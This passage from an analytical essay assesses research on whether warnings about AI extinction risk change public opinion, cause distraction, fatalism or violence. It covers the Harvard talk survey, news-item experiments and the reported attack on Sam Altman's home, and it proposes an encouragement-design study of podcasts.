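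The paper's title is a little stronger than its findings. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes also qualified the point in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The claim that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks also needs qualifying. Participants rated those risks as more likely, which doesn't necessarily mean they worried about them more, and they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally.

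Five short headlines are also a poor substitute for a podcast. Participants read them in a few minutes, without a trusted host or a guest to answer their objections, and gave their ratings soon afterwards. Someone who hears about extinction every week for a year may react differently. The rating scales also let people raise one concern without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited space, so covering one risk can leave less room for others.

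Distraction could therefore still happen among editors, donors and legislators. When the study came out, Arvind Narayanan, who helped develop the normal-technology argument, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He treats the distraction of individuals and of the coalitions that lobby for policy as separate questions, and he doesn't think either has happened. He thinks people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Merve Hickok, who thinks the fight over AI safety has pulled policymakers away from civil rights, would presumably disagree. A survey can't settle that, but counting hearings, grants and bills might. In the news, at least, extinction got too little coverage before late 2024 to have crowded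 out much else.

### An hour at Harvard

The study at the Harvard book event comes closest to testing a long interview. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues beforehand. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

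About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed an anonymous survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

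| Had heard the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

There was no control group: no similar audience answered the same questions before and after a talk about something else. News can't explain much of a change that took about an hour, and neither can random inconsistency in people's answers, which would have moved about as many people down as up. The more serious possibility is that people noticed what the speaker wanted them to think and gave a higher number out of politeness or because the room seemed to agree. Anonymity reduces the pressure to do this but doesn't remove it.

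Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some may have left unimpressed. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would still have been about 4 points.

Soares is also an author of the study, a co-author of the book and the president of an institute that campaigns on this risk, so he has a stake in finding that his talk works. Kestin was on stage too. They published their questions and list most of these weaknesses, which helps, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat the study.

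Newcomers' views may have changed more because they had more to learn from the arguments, or because they were less able to spot a weak step. We can't tell which from the survey. Listeners reported how much they had already heard about the subject only after the talk, when those who had just learned a lot might decide they had known very little. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The fall among experts comes from only two people and may mean nothing.

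Because the audience was self-selected, the result may not hold for other people. The attendees chose to come to an event for a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who would never attend such an event might be easier to persuade, because the argument would be new to them, or harder, because they find it silly.

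### Articles, videos and the choice of words

Existential Risk Observatory has also tested real news items. Its first study, with 500 American and Dutch adults, used articles and videos, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. The videos had more effect than the articles.

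In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven more items to 350 Americans, with 50 people seeing each item. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which called for AI development to be shut down, raised the average estimate most, by 11 points. The smallest rises were about 4 points. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by between 0.7 and 1.5.

These studies had no control groups either, and participants could easily guess their purpose. Participants listed possible causes of human extinction, saw an item about AI and then listed the causes again. Those who added AI the second time may have changed their minds, or the item may just have made them think of AI, which is closer to agenda-setting than to persuasion.

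The observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect. After an item from The Economist, 52% of participants ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction or mentioned it for the first time, compared with about 30% after items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. But the items also differed in content. One of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, so it is a poor test of whether people believe Fox when it predicts disaster. With 50 people per item, small differences also mean little, such as the two-person gap between The Economist (52%) and CNN (48%).

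*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), reports a more careful experiment on framing. Hou and colleagues took explanatory articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They randomly assigned 718 Americans to one version or the other.

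Hou and colleagues found that word choice made almost no difference to people's views. They measured views on 13 topics, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI is good for society. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 topics and was inconclusive on the other. Small effects may still build up over years of reading, but these results give reason to doubt that a single humanlike verb misleads many readers.

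Another 97 people read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The answers on safety testing were about 37 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. For the effect on society, the Bayes factor was over 147,000.

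The result for loss of control was inconclusive, although that is the subject closest to what such articles warn about. The sample of 97 people may have been too small, or the change may have been hard to measure because the questions before and after were different. This part of the experiment also only compared opinions before and after. Still, the packet's content changed some opinions, while the choice of words in the other packets did not. That fits Scheufele and Tewksbury's objection that much of what is called framing is really persuasion by different content.

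### What was left after two months

Most of these researchers measured opinions on the same day. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) followed up later in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Their messages were about jobs and the economy rather than extinction, so the study is only indirect evidence about superintelligence. But it included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and it had a proper control group.

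In October and early November 2024, participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could go on, which ensured that they paid far more attention than people who listen to a podcast while doing something else.

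In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People tended to move away from their earlier beliefs, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that such messages only entrench them. The optimistic statement swayed pessimists, and the other two made optimists in particular more worried about jobs.

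Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any particular policy. They think such messages wear off faster than new information. They also mention that Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, both between the two surveys, gave people other things to think about.

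Some effect may have remained that the follow-up was too small to detect. Only about a quarter of the original participants took part, or roughly 750 per group. By my rough calculation, a follow-up of that size would very probably have detected the original effects if they had not faded, but would more likely than not have missed them if they had shrunk by half.

### Do warnings cause anxiety, fatalism or violence?

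One criticism of warnings is that they frighten people needlessly, which could do harm even if they barely change opinion. The observatory's participants reported more concern right after reading an article or watching a video, but a person can rate her concern at 7 out of 10 without being anxious. To test for anxiety, researchers would have to ask about sleep, mood and intrusive thoughts some weeks later, and none of the results above come from such a follow-up.

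Some people who want to raise awareness share this worry and don't want to judge their success by how much they frighten people. Others reply that adults can cope with bad news and have a right to hear it, and that few people wish nobody had told them about climate change in the 1990s. That reply is convincing when the warning is accurate, but it doesn't justify a title that adds a two-year deadline the guest never gave.

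The charge of fatalism is that people who hear that everyone will die conclude that nothing can be done, and so do nothing. Battiston and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also asked people whether they would sign a real petition about AI and automation. In the control group, 45% were willing. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that by 3.0 and 3.5 points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Gloom about jobs therefore didn't put people off, and reassurance did, slightly. (Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign, so willingness is a weak guide to action.)

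But the pessimistic politician offered a remedy, which many warnings about superintelligence don't. Hou and colleagues' finding about safety testing is also ambiguous, because someone who loses faith in tests may give up or may decide that companies should stop building the systems. At Harvard, agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose slightly after the talk, from 93% to 96%. That is hard to reconcile with widespread resignation, though agreeing with a statement takes little effort. To test directly whether a remedy matters, researchers could give two groups the same warning and tell only one what they could do about it.

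The most serious criticism of alarming messages is that they lead to violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. They charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty in May.

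There is some evidence linking an attack on Sam Altman's home to fears about AI. According to court filings cited in *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax, the suspect's writings warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives. PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

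His lawyer gives a different explanation. She told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" and acted in a mental health crisis, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July she was describing the crisis as acute psychosis, and that a court had heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. The two explanations could both be true, since fear of extinction may have led him to choose the target and illness may have made him willing to attack. Each side in a criminal case has reasons to stress one of them.

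Altman wrote after the attack that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He was referring to an "incendiary article" about him, probably a critical profile in The New Yorker, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). He also called fear and anxiety about AI justified, welcomed good-faith criticism and asked people to tone down their rhetoric. Chris Lehane, another OpenAI executive, blamed "doomers" instead.

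The experiments can't show whether warnings cause violence, because they are too small to detect very rare effects. If a message made one listener in ten million violent, to use a hypothetical figure, a study of 11,000 people would almost certainly find nothing, but an audience of 20 million would produce two attacks. Speakers therefore can't cite small average effects as proof that their words are harmless. Nor can their critics cite one attack as proof of harm, because a man in a psychotic crisis might have fixed on another target if he had never heard of superintelligence.

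The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI both condemned the attack. Advocates can also reply that if the danger is real, silence about it could lead to far more deaths than a rare act of violence. That is a reason to keep warning people, but not to do so carelessly. A speaker can say a company is taking an unacceptable risk without calling its staff murderers, and can suggest lawful actions to frightened listeners.

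### How to measure what a podcast does

Researchers can't force people to watch a two-hour interview, and people who finish one voluntarily are self-selected. Researchers can address this with an encouragement design, in which they offer a randomly chosen group a small payment to watch an episode. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they watched.

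One group could receive Steven Bartlett's interview with Kokotajlo, and another Ed Zitron's sceptical interview on the same show. A comparison group would receive an episode of that show about dementia, and all three groups would be paid the same amount. Some weeks beforehand, everyone would answer questions about AI, mixed with questions on other subjects to hide the study's purpose. They would answer the AI questions again one week, three months and six months after the episode.

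Not everyone who gets the offer will watch, and some people in the comparison group will find the episode on their own. The researchers can allow for both:

Effect of watching = difference in average answers ÷ difference in the share who watched

If 60% of the Kokotajlo group watch his episode, compared with 10% of the comparison group, and the Kokotajlo group's average estimate of the risk ends up 3 points higher, the effect of watching is 3 points divided by the 0.5 difference in viewing rates, or 6 points. This figure applies to people who watched because of the offer, not to fans who would have watched anyway. It also assumes that the offer affects opinions only by getting people to watch, which is why the comparison group needs an offer too.

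The study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people. If estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes 16 × 10², or 1,600 people per group, at the final survey. If only a quarter of participants were still answering by then, as in Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, the study would have to start with about 6,400 people per group, or more than 19,000 across three groups. Paying participants more to complete the later surveys would probably cost less than recruiting that many people.

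Comparing Zitron's episode with Kokotajlo's would test whether alarm is especially persuasive. If Zitron's viewers become less worried by about as much as Kokotajlo's become more worried, long interviews probably move viewers toward the guest's view, whatever it is. Another group could watch both episodes in random order, since regular subscribers hear guests who contradict each other. A separate group could see only the titles and thumbnails, which are all that most people see.

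The surveys should ask people about present harms as well as extinction, how anxious they feel, and whether they feel they can do anything. They should also offer a chance to act, such as a link for writing to a politician. Random assignment would keep an event like the July break-in from favouring one group, but the researchers would still need to repeat the study at different times, because an interview about rogue AI may be much more persuasive in the week after a real attack than in a quiet month.
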